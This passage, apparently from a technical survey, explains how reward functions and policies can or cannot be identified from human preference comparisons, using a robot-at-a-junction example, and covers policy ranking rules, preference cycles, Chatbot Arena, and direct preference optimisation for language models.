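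Unlimited comparisons of actions determine the optimal policies if the labeller judges each action by what optimal behaviour would achieve afterwards, but not if the labeller judges by immediate reward. A correct ranking of states is enough to determine them only when every action has only one possible outcome in each state. Whether comparisons of trajectories or segments are enough depends on the preference model and on the labeller's mistakes.

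### Why regret comparisons fix the optimal policies

Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable. The proof has four steps:

1. A segment has a regret of 0 if all its actions are optimal and a positive regret otherwise.
2. If the labeller chooses the segment with lower regret more than half the time, unlimited answers give a complete ranking of the segments. Those at the top are exactly the ones made up of optimal actions.
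3. Every optimal action appears in some top segment, and no other action does. The top segments therefore show which actions are optimal in each state, and so which policies are optimal.
4. Any reward function that reproduces the labeller's answers produces the same top segments, and so the same optimal policies.

In the junction example, driving onto the bridge is the only move with any regret, so it ranks below all the others. The proof holds whether or not the labeller makes mistakes, but it assumes the labeller can recognise optimal behaviour.

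### Rankings of outcomes and choices under risk

The partial return model fails the test. Suppose that reaching the goal over the bridge pays 13 instead of 10.

| | Crossing pays 10 | Crossing pays 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Return: bridge, reaches goal | 9 | 12 |
| Return: road | 8 | 8 |
| Return: bridge, falls in | −21 | −21 |
| Expected return: always bridge | 6 | 8.7 |
| Expected return: always road | 8 | 8 |

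In both cases, a labeller who compares complete runs and never makes a mistake prefers a successful crossing to the road, and the road to a fall. But the robot should take the road in the first case and the bridge in the second. Knox and colleagues use a similar example in their proof. A safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The labeller's answers are the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risk is worth taking only if the prize is above 10.

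In the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a ranking of outcomes gives only their order, but choosing under risk also requires the relative sizes of the gaps between them. At the junction, the bridge is better if a fall loses less than nine times what a successful crossing gains, both relative to taking the road. With a payment of 10, a fall loses 29 and a success gains 1, so the road is better. Raising the payment to 13 increases the gain to 4, which makes the bridge better.

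One way to learn the sizes is to ask labellers to choose between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For example, a labeller could choose between the road for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of a successful crossing and a 10% chance of a fall. The answer changes when the payment rises from 10 to 13. Regret comparisons already contain this information, because a labeller who judges the decision to cross has weighed its possible outcomes.

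Mistakes can also reveal the size of the gap between rewards. Under the logistic formula, a labeller prefers a successful crossing to the road 73% of the time if the crossing's reward is 10 and 98% of the time if it is 13. An algorithm that sees enough answers can tell the two cases apart, so a labeller who makes mistakes in this pattern is more informative than one who makes none. The error rate has to depend on the gap. If the labeller gave the wrong answer 10% of the time however large the gap, they would prefer the crossing 90% of the time in both cases.

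Marklund and Van Roy found a third source of this information in long sequences. Suppose someone returns the robot to J after every trip, including from the river. Ten trips over the bridge with one fall have a total return of 9 × 9 − 21 = 60, and ten trips by road have 80. If the reward for crossing is 13, the bridge total rises to 87. A labeller who never makes a mistake therefore prefers the road sequence in the first case and the bridge sequence in the second. In this way, error-free comparisons of segments of every length can identify the labeller's goals under the bootstrapped return model, but people would have to judge very long sequences. With short segments, identification again depends on assumptions about mistakes.

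An algorithm that uses only the order of outcomes does well when nothing depends on chance. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) trains a policy on comparisons of how runs continue from a given step, without learning a reward. In deterministic tasks, the optimal policy is stable under this training. When outcomes depend on chance, the training can favour an action that wins more often but has a lower average reward, like the bridge at J. Numerical rewards do not always prevent this error. GRPO, a reward-based method that rescales rewards within each group of runs, also chose a gamble with a lower average reward in all 20 of Yu's test runs.

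Order can also be insufficient when the policy is deliberately kept random. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) analyses the usual training objective for language models, which penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point. Two utility functions that rank the responses identically lead to the same policy when the penalty is zero, but can lead to different policies when it is not.

### Segment length, constant shifts and discounting

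Partial return can fail even when nothing is random. Suppose the robot can go up to the next floor by lift, with a penalty of 3, or by two flights of stairs, with a penalty of 1 each. A labeller who compares single moves and never makes a mistake prefers a flight of stairs to the lift. The labeller would give the same answer if each flight had a penalty of 2, but then the stairs would total 4 and the lift would be better. Knox and colleagues show how to construct such a case for any fixed segment length.

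In that example, mistakes in the logistic pattern would reveal the difference, but they do not help if the two reward functions differ by a constant. If we subtract 3 from every reward at the junction, the expected return falls from 6 to 0 for the bridge, which takes two moves, and from 8 to −1 for the road, which takes three. The bridge is now better, but any two segments of equal length lose the same amount, so the answers do not change.

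Knox and colleagues report that, with both simulated and human answers, the partial return model performed catastrophically in small grid tasks unless they corrected for this.

If all runs have the same length, the constant is harmless because it changes every return equally. Knox and colleagues suspect this partly explains why researchers often give their tasks a fixed length. Another solution is to compare segments of different lengths. For example, in complete runs, subtracting 3 from every reward increases the successful crossing's lead over the road from 1 to 4, so a labeller who follows the logistic formula would choose it 98% of the time instead of 73%.

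Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added comparisons to their human data to deal with the problem. As they expected, this made little difference to the regret model. A constant that changes the best route also changes the regrets. After the subtraction, for example, driving onto the bridge has a regret of 0 and taking the road has a regret of 1.

When segments contain only one move, the partial return is a single reward, so the answers contain no information about the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The researcher has to supply it separately, and the choice can change which route is better at the junction. With a discount factor of 0.9, the road is worth 6.2 and the bridge 5.3, but with 0.7 the road is worth 3.2 and the bridge 3.9. The regret model does not have this problem, because regret depends on the discount factor even for a single move.

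### Changes to the reward that comparisons miss

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward function leave all the labeller's answers the same. They assumed that the labeller judges by return and that the algorithm knows the discount factor.

One such change, potential shaping, assigns a number to each state. For every move, it adds the number of the state the robot enters to the reward and subtracts the number of the state it leaves. (With discounting, the added number is first multiplied by the discount factor.) If R's number is 5 and every other state's is 0, the reward for moving from J to R becomes 4 instead of −1, and the reward for moving from R to R2 becomes −6 instead of −1. The road still has a return of 8. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential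 shaping never changes the optimal policies.

| What the labeller compares | Mistakes | Changes that unlimited answers miss | Optimal policies fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | Logistic | Rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
| Complete runs | Logistic | Shaping with the same number for all start states; rewards for moves the robot can never reach | Yes |
| Lotteries over complete runs | None | As above, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number | Yes |
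| Segments of any length | None | At least multiplication and rewards for impossible moves; in some tasks, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |
| Complete runs | None | At least everything listed for lotteries | Not always |

The result in the first row is stronger than it would be in practice, because "any length" includes an empty segment. Comparing a move with an empty segment shows whether the move is worth more or less than nothing, which rules out a constant shift. Most methods compare only segments of equal length, so they can't make this comparison.

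Skalse and colleagues also considered changes to the environment, a case where partial return has an advantage over regret. Regret depends on the average over an action's possible outcomes, so it does not reveal the reward for each one. The move from B gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, an average of 7. A reward function that gives 7 in either case leaves all the regrets unchanged. But if someone adds railings to the bridge, the bridge is worth 9 under the true rewards, which beats the road, and only 6 under the alternative.

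Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards may depend on the next state, then data that can be calculated from the long-term values of actions, such as regret comparisons, do not constrain the learned rewards wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones. If people's mistakes follow a logistic model, however, partial-return comparisons of segments of any length determine the reward for each possible outcome, so they remain useful when the transition probabilities change.

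### Unknown patterns of mistakes

Inferring how much better one outcome is than another from error rates requires the right formula. Suppose the labeller prefers a successful crossing to the road 70% of the time, and the road to a fall 99.99% of the time. By the logistic formula, a fall loses about 11 times as much as a success gains, so the robot should take the road. If mistakes instead follow the cumulative normal curve that Wilson's group used, a fall loses only about 7 times as much, and the robot should take the bridge.

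Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that the optimal policy can be impossible to determine even if the curve relating differences in return to preference probabilities is known to be one of just two. Their method works when the curve is known and its slope never falls below some minimum α. It keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. If these roughly agree on how a new run compares with one fixed run, the method uses their estimate without asking the labeller. Otherwise, the labeller compares the two runs many times, and the method uses the curve to convert the share of wins into a difference in return. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then use these differences as rewards, without needing more experience of the environment than it would with true rewards. However, the number of questions grows with 1/α², and the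 slope of the logistic curve falls quickly, from 0.25 when two runs are equally good to 0.018 when their returns differ by 4 and 0.00012 when they differ by 9.

Zhang and Ying do not need to know the curve because they estimate only which of two policies has the higher value, not by how much. They assume only that the labeller is more likely to prefer the better run. At the junction, even estimating which policy is better is impossible if the labeller compares single runs and never makes a mistake, because the answers are the same whether the reward for crossing is 10 or 13.

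With several labellers, their reliability is also unknown. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each labeller a trust value that multiplies the difference in return inside the logistic formula. Only the product of trust and return difference affects the answers, so doubling everyone's trust and halving all the returns fits equally well without changing the best policy. But if trust can be negative, as for a labeller who usually picks the worse run, reversing the sign of every trust value and every return also fits, and the best policy becomes the worst. Ruling out this reversal requires some reason, beyond the comparisons themselves, to believe that at least one labeller usually picks the better run.

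Drago and colleagues extend the analysis to labellers who may find two runs incomparable because their goals conflict. Assuming their own version of the logistic formula and sufficiently varied comparisons, they prove that the answers determine the sum of the goals' utilities, so a policy that maximises the sum is safe to use. The individual goals are harder to recover. With two goals, such as speed and safety, the algorithm cannot determine which is which and may misestimate how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of goals fit the same answers.

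### Limited data and real labellers

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of their results. Nobody has unlimited comparisons, and people's mistakes need not follow a formula. A model can therefore be identifiable and still be of little practical use.

The junction shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the algorithm knows every return except that of a fall, and the labeller follows the logistic formula. The road is the right choice if a fall has a return below −1. If the return were −1, the labeller would prefer the fall to the road only about once in 8,100 comparisons. To rule out that value with 95% confidence, the algorithm would need about 24,000 comparisons of the same two runs, with the labeller preferring the road every time. Asking about the lottery would be much quicker. The road is worth 8 and the lottery 6, so a labeller who applied the same formula to expected returns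 would choose the road 88% of the time, and a few dozen answers would be enough.

Real datasets rarely allow such counting. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that preference data for language models usually contain only one comparison of each pair of responses. They also doubt that error rates measure importance. Almost everyone would prefer correct spelling to an obvious mistake and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large.

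Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less error than a model trained on comparisons. Part of this difference is expected, because only the first model was trained on the quantity being predicted. The labellers also never had to pay the amounts they gave.

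*ResponseRank* (2025) argues that existing methods can nevertheless work because a neural network has to fit all the comparisons with one consistent utility function and tends to give similar items similar utilities. It can therefore pool evidence from many similar pairs, even if each appears only once. But pooling does not correct the error that arises when people's choices do not follow the logistic formula. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting the formula in this case produces the closest approximation, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The learned utilities then depend partly on which pairs the researcher chose to show. The amount of data needed also depends on the margins between the options and on how well the comparisons connect them.

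Some wrong answers do more harm than others. With 25% of the answers wrong, Yu's method was barely affected when the mistakes were concentrated among pairs of nearly equal runs, but it collapsed when they were spread randomly across pairs.

Identifiability thus does not reliably predict whether a method will work, but it does help show when more data will not help. If two reward functions predict the same answers, a larger dataset cannot separate them, and the failures caused by constant shifts show that this matters in practice. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) study a language model that has to choose among many learned skills. They show that in the worst case, even with unlimited error-free comparisons, the best possible result falls short of the optimum by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of skills. They also cite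 a proof that a small number of numerical ratings can keep this factor below a fixed limit.

If such information is unavailable, the algorithm still has to choose among the reward functions that fit the comparisons. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a linear program that finds one when the labeller makes no mistakes. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes planning for the worst case among all of them. If the comparisons leave open whether the reward for crossing the bridge is 10 or 13, a robot using the second method would take the road, because the road's expected return is at most 0.7 below that of the better route, whereas the bridge's could be 2 below.

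## Comparing whole policies

A reinforcement learning algorithm has to output a policy, so it ultimately needs a ranking of policies. If a labeller could supply that ranking directly, the algorithm could keep the better of two policies without having to infer which step of a run the labeller liked, or whether the labeller was thinking of rewards, regret or the future.

A policy is hard to show to a labeller, though, because it covers every state, including states the robot may rarely reach. The labeller could look at its parameters, the numbers that define it. At the junction there is only one, the probability p of taking the bridge, and a person who knows the odds of a fall could compare p = 1 with p = 0. But many policies are neural networks with a hundred or more parameters, and nobody can tell from those numbers how a robot will behave. The labeller then has to watch runs, which are only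 a sample of the policy's behaviour. A robot that always takes the bridge crosses safely in nine runs out of ten, so a labeller who watches only a few runs may not see it fall.

### From runs to policies

Wirth and Fürnkranz list three rules that rank policies using only the order in which the labeller puts runs.

| Rule | Policy π₁ ranks above policy π₂ if |
|---|---|
| Dominance | every run of π₁ is better than every run of π₂ |
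| Stochastic dominance | for every possible run T, π₁ is at least as likely as π₂ to produce a run at least as good as T |
| Probability of winning | a random run of π₁ beats a random run of π₂ more often than it loses |

Dominance is the natural choice when neither the policies nor the environment involves chance, because each policy then produces a single run from each starting state. Otherwise it is of little use. If every policy gives every action a nonzero probability, then any policy can produce any run, and none dominates another.

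Stochastic dominance allows for some bad luck. Suppose a low railing halves the risk of a fall, from 10% to 5%. A robot on the improved bridge can still fall while a robot on the old one gets across, so dominance fails. But the improved bridge is more likely to give a successful crossing and less likely to give a fall, so it stochastically dominates the old one. The rule doesn't settle the choice between the original bridge and the road:

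| Probability of a run at least as good as | Always bridge | Always road |
|---|---|---|
| A successful crossing (return 9) | 0.9 | 0 |
| The road run (return 8) | 0.9 | 1 |
| A fall (return −21) | 1 | 1 |

The bridge is ahead in the first row and the road in the second, so neither policy stochastically dominates the other. When one policy does dominate, it has at least as high an expected return under any numbers that preserve the labeller's order, and it wins at least as often as it loses. The three rules and expected return can conflict only on pairs like this one, where one policy is usually a little better and occasionally much worse.

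The probability of winning ranks every pair of policies, and it ranks the bridge first. The size of the loss doesn't affect this probability, so the bridge would still win 90% of the time if a fall had a return of −21,000.

An algorithm that only counts wins will still choose the bridge if the labeller makes mistakes according to the logistic formula. Such a labeller prefers a successful crossing to the road run 73% of the time and almost never prefers a fall, so the bridge wins 0.9 × 0.73, or about 66%, of the comparisons.

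Expected utility instead averages the numbers given to the runs:

U(π) = Σ P(τ | π) U(τ), summed over the runs τ that the policy can produce.

This puts the road first, but only if the algorithm knows roughly how much worse a fall is than the road run.

Showing several runs at once can make the two approaches agree. Suppose the labeller watches n bridge runs and n road runs and prefers the batch with the higher total. With fewer than 30 runs in a batch, the bridge wins only if the robot never falls, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. This is 53% for six runs and 48% for seven, so the road wins more often in batches of seven. As batches get larger, the totals approach n times the expected returns, in relative terms. However, with batches of seven, the labeller has to watch fourteen runs to answer one question, and weigh one disaster against six small gains.

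### Policies that beat each other in a circle

The probability of winning can also produce cycles, a defect that Wirth and Fürnkranz mention in a single sentence. For example, a cycle can occur among three policies that each have three equally likely returns.

| Policy | Possible returns | Average | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | B | C |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | C | A |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A | B |

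Comparing A with B gives nine equally likely pairs of returns. A wins five of them, with 2 against 1, 4 against 1, and 9 against each of B's three returns. B beats C and C beats A with the same probability, 5/9, so an algorithm that keeps whichever policy wins will cycle through the three policies forever.

The labeller's judgements follow the returns exactly and order the nine possible runs consistently, so the cycle comes from the rule that turns judgements of runs into a ranking of policies. All three policies have the same expected return. If C's best return rose from 7 to 7.5, C would have the highest expected return, but the win probabilities would not change, so the cycle would remain.

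One way to break a circle is to give each policy a score. Wirth and Fürnkranz describe one such score, the probability that a run of the policy beats a run of some other policy from the same state. Scores cannot form a circle, but they depend on which opponents are included. Suppose each policy scores a point for every rival it beats, so A, B and C have one point each. Now add a policy D, which always returns 4.5. B and C each beat D two times out of three, but A beats it only one time out of three. B and C move up to two points and A stays on one, so adding D puts A behind them, even though D is worse on average than any of the three.

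### Ranking demonstrated policies

Akrour's group wanted to train swarms of small robots. A person can seldom say what each robot in a swarm should do, let alone demonstrate it, but can often tell which of two swarms is behaving better. Simulators were also too slow and inaccurate for large swarms. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, therefore designed a method that repeats four steps:

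1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. An expert ranks it among the policies demonstrated earlier.
3. The algorithm fits a utility function to the ranking.
4. The robot tries out new policies on its own, scores them with the utility function plus a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour, and picks the best one to demonstrate next.

The method covers only deterministic policies, so one demonstration can stand for the whole policy, apart from the effects of sensor noise and the robot's starting position.

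The utility function used the share of time that the robot spent in each cluster of similar states. It could not use the policy's parameters directly, because two policies with nearly equal parameters may behave quite differently. Each policy was a small neural network with 121 weights, and a slight change in one weight can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere else.

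In the main test, a simulated robot had to cross a maze. With this method, it reached the far end after 39 demonstrations on average. A version that had no learned utility function and showed the expert every candidate needed 140. The method needed fewer because, in step 4, the robot tried out 70 candidates for each one it demonstrated. When the researchers fitted the utility function to the 121 weights instead, the method had no advantage. In a second task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the learned function reduced the number of demonstrations by a factor of about ten. A program supplied the rankings in both tasks.

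Ranking a new policy among 38 earlier ones is more work than a single comparison. Even an expert who halves the list each time needs five or six comparisons to find its place. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, cut this to one by asking only whether the new demonstration was better than the best so far. They also chose the demonstrations more carefully. For a candidate run x and the current best run b, the algorithm estimates

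E[max(U(x), U(b))],

averaged over all the utility functions U that fit the answers so far. This favours candidates that may turn out to be much better than the current best, even if they probably are not. Since averaging over all such functions is impractical, the algorithm uses two of them, one fitted as if the expert will prefer the new run and one as if the expert will not.

On the cancer treatment simulation and the car in the valley, this method needed about 15 comparisons to perform as well as a method that started from an expert's demonstration. Each answer gave one bit of information. A program again supplied the answers, without mistakes.

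*APRIL* defines the value of a policy as its expected utility over runs, not its probability of winning, and it estimated each candidate treatment's score by averaging over 11 runs. This averaging protects only against dangers the expert has seen, because the fitted utility function gives zero weight to any kind of state that has appeared in no demonstration. If the robot crosses the bridge safely in its only demonstration there, the algorithm can still count the river as neutral, even after estimating from the robot's own trials that one run in ten ends in the river.

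### Racing policies against each other

Róbert Busa-Fekete and colleagues did without a utility function and ranked policies by their wins. As Wirth and colleagues point out, this treats each policy as an arm of a duelling bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. The algorithm, published in 2013 and extended in 2014, is a form of evolutionary search:

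1. It draws a handful of candidate policies, seven in the main experiment, from a distribution over the parameters.
2. It runs each candidate several times and compares the runs of every pair of candidates. An incomparable pair of runs counts as half a win for each side.
3. It computes each pair's share of wins with a margin of error, and treats the pair as decided once the margin excludes one half.
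4. It stops the race when it is confident which three candidates beat the most rivals, and moves the distribution towards them.

The margin comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. After n runs of each policy, the true share of wins lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the observed share, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If the observed share matches the true one, separating the bridge from the road, at 90% to 10%, takes 12 runs of each, and separating policies A and B, at 5/9 to 4/9, takes about 600. A real race needs still more, because the confidence must hold for many pairs at once.

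Counting how many rivals each candidate beats lets the algorithm handle cycles. It cannot determine which of A, B and C is best, but if all three beat every other candidate, they take the top three places. More generally, if the algorithm keeps enough candidates, it will probably keep every member of the smallest group whose members all beat every candidate outside it.

The algorithm needs very many comparisons because it compares every run of one candidate with every run of the other. With 100 runs each, the maximum in the experiments, that makes 10,000 comparisons per pair and 210,000 for the 21 pairs in one round. A program can do that easily. A person could compare each run only once and get the same guarantee from 100 answers per pair, but that is still 2,100 answers per round. Wirth and colleagues add that every new pair of policies needs new answers.

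An advantage of the method is that it needs no numerical values for outcomes. The group tested it on the cancer simulation, using Fürnkranz's rule for comparing treatments, and no other method they tried beat it on both tumour size and toxicity. They then changed the simulation so that fewer patients died. The two methods trained on comparisons collected no more total reward than a constant or a random dose, but more of their patients survived than under any other method. The group took this as a sign that the reward function, which gave −60 for a death, did not express the real aim of the treatment.

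### A robot that hands over a bottle

The methods described so far got their answers from programs. *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee, 2016) used people, who walked up to a robot arm and took a 1.5-litre water bottle from it. A policy had only seven parameters: four for the stiffness of the arm, one for how readily the fingers let go, and two for the distances at which the arm starts and stops tracking the person's hand. After a handover, the person either compared it with an earlier one or rated it from 1 to 10.

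The algorithm learned a utility R directly over the seven parameters ω and the speed s of the person's hand. It assumed that the probability of preferring handover i to handover j is

Φ((R(ωᵢ, sᵢ) − R(ωⱼ, sⱼ)) / (√2 σ)),

which uses the same normal curve Φ as the formula of Wilson's group, with σ again measuring how noisy the answers are. Parameters worked here, although they had failed in the maze, because the designers had chosen seven quantities with a direct physical meaning. A slightly stiffer arm hands over a bottle in a slightly different way.

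Learning began with 40 handovers and continued in batches of 10. After each batch, the algorithm scored 500 imaginary handovers with the learned utility and adjusted the policy, so people evaluated only a small share of the handovers it used. Over five repetitions, the estimated rating rose from 6.8 to about 8. The arm learned to turn more freely with the person's hand and to yield more vertically when the hand was moving fast. These changes made handovers quicker and reduced the forces on the person. The higher rating is weaker evidence because it comes from the utility function that the algorithm was trying to maximise. Kupcsik and colleagues also note that they tested one object with a small number of people.

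A utility over parameters is not necessarily an expected utility. The formula treats luck as noise in the answers, so if people only compared runs, it would fit the win probabilities and rate the bridge above the road. Ratings could in principle correct this, but only if the scale went low enough. If someone gave a successful crossing 9, the road 8 and a fall the minimum of 1, the bridge would average 8.2 and still come first. The difference between the two utilities matters less for handing over bottles, where the worst outcome is probably that the robot fails to release the bottle.

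### Comparing a policy with a slightly altered copy

A policy search can also use comparisons to estimate whether a small change would make the current policy better or worse, as Zhang and Ying do in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024). Their algorithm changes all the parameters slightly in a random direction, has people compare runs of the old and new policies, converts their votes into an estimated difference in value, and updates the parameters accordingly. A variant changes only some of the parameters at a time. Neither version learns a reward function.

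At the junction, the value of a policy is 8 − 2p. If the robot takes the bridge half the time (p = 0.5) and the altered copy takes it 60% of the time (p = 0.6), the copy is worth 0.2 less. Dividing the change in value, −0.2, by the change in p, 0.1, gives a slope of −2, so the algorithm lowers p.

A difference of 0.2 is hard to detect because the returns of single runs range from −21 to 9, and the difference between two random runs has a standard deviation of about 9.5. Even if people could report the difference within each pair of runs exactly, the algorithm would need about 9,000 pairs to bring the standard error down to 0.1. Comparing "always bridge" with "always road", which differ by 2, would take about 80 pairs for the same relative precision. Small changes show more accurately which way to adjust the policy, but evaluating them takes many more runs.

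Votes are also less informative than exact differences. Almost everyone prefers the road to a fall, but under the logistic formula a unanimous vote does not correspond to any finite difference, so the algorithm has to substitute a number. The road comes out ahead only if that number is more than nine times the successful crossing's lead of 1. Justifying a 9 from votes alone would take thousands of people, so with a panel of ten, the robot's route depends on which number the designer chooses.

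*SP3O* notes that perturbation and evolutionary methods usually improve more slowly than methods that calculate the direction of improvement, especially with large networks. Its own algorithm outperformed Zhang and Ying's in most settings. *SP3O* also estimates the difference in value between two policies, but by reweighting segments that a third policy has already produced, so the people answering never see runs from the two policies it compares.

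### Two replies to cycles

If policies beat each other in a circle, one option is to replace the single best policy with a mixture, where the robot draws a policy at random with fixed probabilities before each run. A von Neumann winner is a mixture that no policy beats more than half the time. When the number of policies is finite, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists. For A, B and C, it draws each policy with probability 1/3. Against A, for example, it wins half the time when it draws A, 4/9 of the time when it draws B and 5/9 when it draws C, which averages to one half.

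Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed this solution for language models in 2023, under the name Nash learning from human feedback. Their method learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, then searches for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time against those of any other policy. In 2024 Gokul Swamy and colleagues simplified the search by having a policy compete with itself. The agent produces several runs, a labeller or a learned model compares them, and each run's reward is the share of the other runs it beats. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises that reward. Swamy and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot control, including cases with cyclic preferences.

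The main argument for the mixture is that cycles can reflect what people actually prefer. Suppose three people share a robot that can behave in three ways, X, Y and Z. The first person ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three people prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No utility function can reproduce these majorities, and the logistic formula can only rate all three behaviors equally. To apply expected utility here, someone has to decide how much one person's wishes count against another's, and comparisons contain no information about that. The mixture requires no such decision, and it treats the three people alike.

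The von Neumann winner can still give odd results. In Tsuchiya's website example, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The von Neumann winner shows C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth each, although A has the highest average score against the other two and B usually loses to A. A designer may also not want a robot that changes its behaviour at random.

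Supporters of expected utility have a stronger objection, which doesn't depend on a cycle. At the junction, the von Neumann winner is "always take the bridge", because nothing beats it more than half the time. Training on Swamy's reward also pushes the robot onto the bridge. If the robot currently takes the bridge half the time, and ties count as half a win, a bridge run beats on average 70% of the robot's other runs and a road run only 30%. Over 1,000 trips, always taking the bridge would win about 900 of the comparisons with the road but earn 6,000 points instead of 8,000. Anyone affected by the total, or by the hundred falls, should prefer the road.

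Which reply is better depends on where the cycle comes from. In the example with returns from 1 to 9, a single labeller has consistent preferences and chance creates the cycle. Expected utility removes it, while the mixture optimises for something the labeller did not ask for. When the cycle comes from disagreement between people, averaging over chance does not remove it, and the mixture is a reasonable compromise if nobody can say how strongly each person feels. Data that record only wins do not show which case applies. To distinguish them, an algorithm also needs a record of which runs were shown, who judged them, and preferably how large the difference was.

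### Ranking finished policies in 2025 and 2026

People now compare whole policies on a large scale, mostly to evaluate them after training. In RoboArena, which a group of research institutions set up in 2025, evaluators in different laboratories choose a task, run two robot policies on it without knowing which is which, and report which did better. The first results covered seven policies and more than 600 paired runs, or about 29 for each of the 21 pairs. A win rate based on 29 runs has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points, so the ranking depends on a statistical model that pools results across pairs.

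Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, does the same for language models. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one. The site fits a score for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each answer is a single run of a policy, so the score measures how often a model wins, not how good its answers are on average. A model that was slightly better nine times out of ten and disastrous the tenth time would get a high score. The formula also cannot represent a circle, so three models that beat each other the way A, B and C do would appear tied.

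Rankings of this kind are a poor training signal on their own. After hundreds or thousands of votes, a developer learns which of two finished models people prefer, but not what to change. The rankings do influence which model a company releases. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4, which was in effect a policy search with labels from the public. The individual votes are more useful for training than the ranking because each vote compares two specific answers, and a developer can fit a reward model to those comparisons.

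In robotics, training directly on comparisons of policies is still limited to small problems like the handover. *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (2025) again uses preference learning to improve how a robot passes objects to a moving person. In its user studies, dynamic handovers took less time and were more comfortable than those in which the robot holds still. This result supports dynamic handovers in general but does not show how much preference learning contributed.

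## Which objects are compared when language models are trained

To train a language model on preferences, developers usually show a labeller a prompt and two responses and ask which response is better. A response can count as a single action, a complete trajectory, or a segment of a longer one. The learned score means something different in each case, even though the data look the same.

### Three readings of one comparison

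On the simplest reading, the prompt is a state and each response is one action. The run ends after the response, so there are no later decisions to plan for. Researchers call a task with one decision per run a bandit problem.

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token is treated as an action, the state is the text so far, and adding a given token always leads to the same next state. The response is then a complete trajectory, from the prompt to the marker that ends the response.

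In a chat, a response is also a one-turn segment of a conversation. The whole response is the action, and the next state depends on the user's reply. The score's meaning then depends on the preference model, as it did for the robot clips.

| Reading | What the learned score means | What it assumes about later turns |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | How good the response is | There are none |
| Trajectory of tokens | The sum of the tokens' rewards | There are none |
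| Segment, judged by partial return | The reward for this turn | They earn rewards of their own, which the score leaves out |
| Segment, judged by regret | How far the response falls short of the best one | The conversation continues as well as possible |
| Segment, judged by bootstrapped return | The reward for this turn plus what the labeller expects to follow | The conversation continues as the labeller expects |

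Standard fine-tuning mixes the bandit and token readings. It learns one score for the whole response, then trains the model with an algorithm that treats every token as an action and gives the score only at the last one. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call this a contradiction. Knox and colleagues see choosing token by token as a convenience that makes it manageable to choose among an enormous number of possible responses. In their view, the whole response is the real action because only the finished response reaches the user.

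### Direct preference optimisation

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023, using the bandit reading. Ordinary fine-tuning first learns a score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. It then looks for the policy π with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref. A constant β sets the size of the penalty. DPO avoids learning the score separately:

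1. The best policy for this objective has a known formula, π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).
3. The logistic formula uses only the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels.
4. The algorithm adjusts π directly, to make the labeller's choices as probable as possible.

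If w(y) stands for π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the resulting preference model is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = w(y₁)^β / (w(y₁)^β + w(y₂)^β).

If training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of the other, the formula predicts that the labeller prefers the first response 80% of the time when β is 1 and 67% when β is 0.5. Khorasani and colleagues' formula for comparing actions has the same form but has no reference model.

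The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the DPO formula always contained one term per token. The 2023 derivation gave those terms no meaning of their own. Rafailov and colleagues supplied one a year later. They showed that under the best policy, the term for a token a, written after the text s, is

β log[π\*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s),

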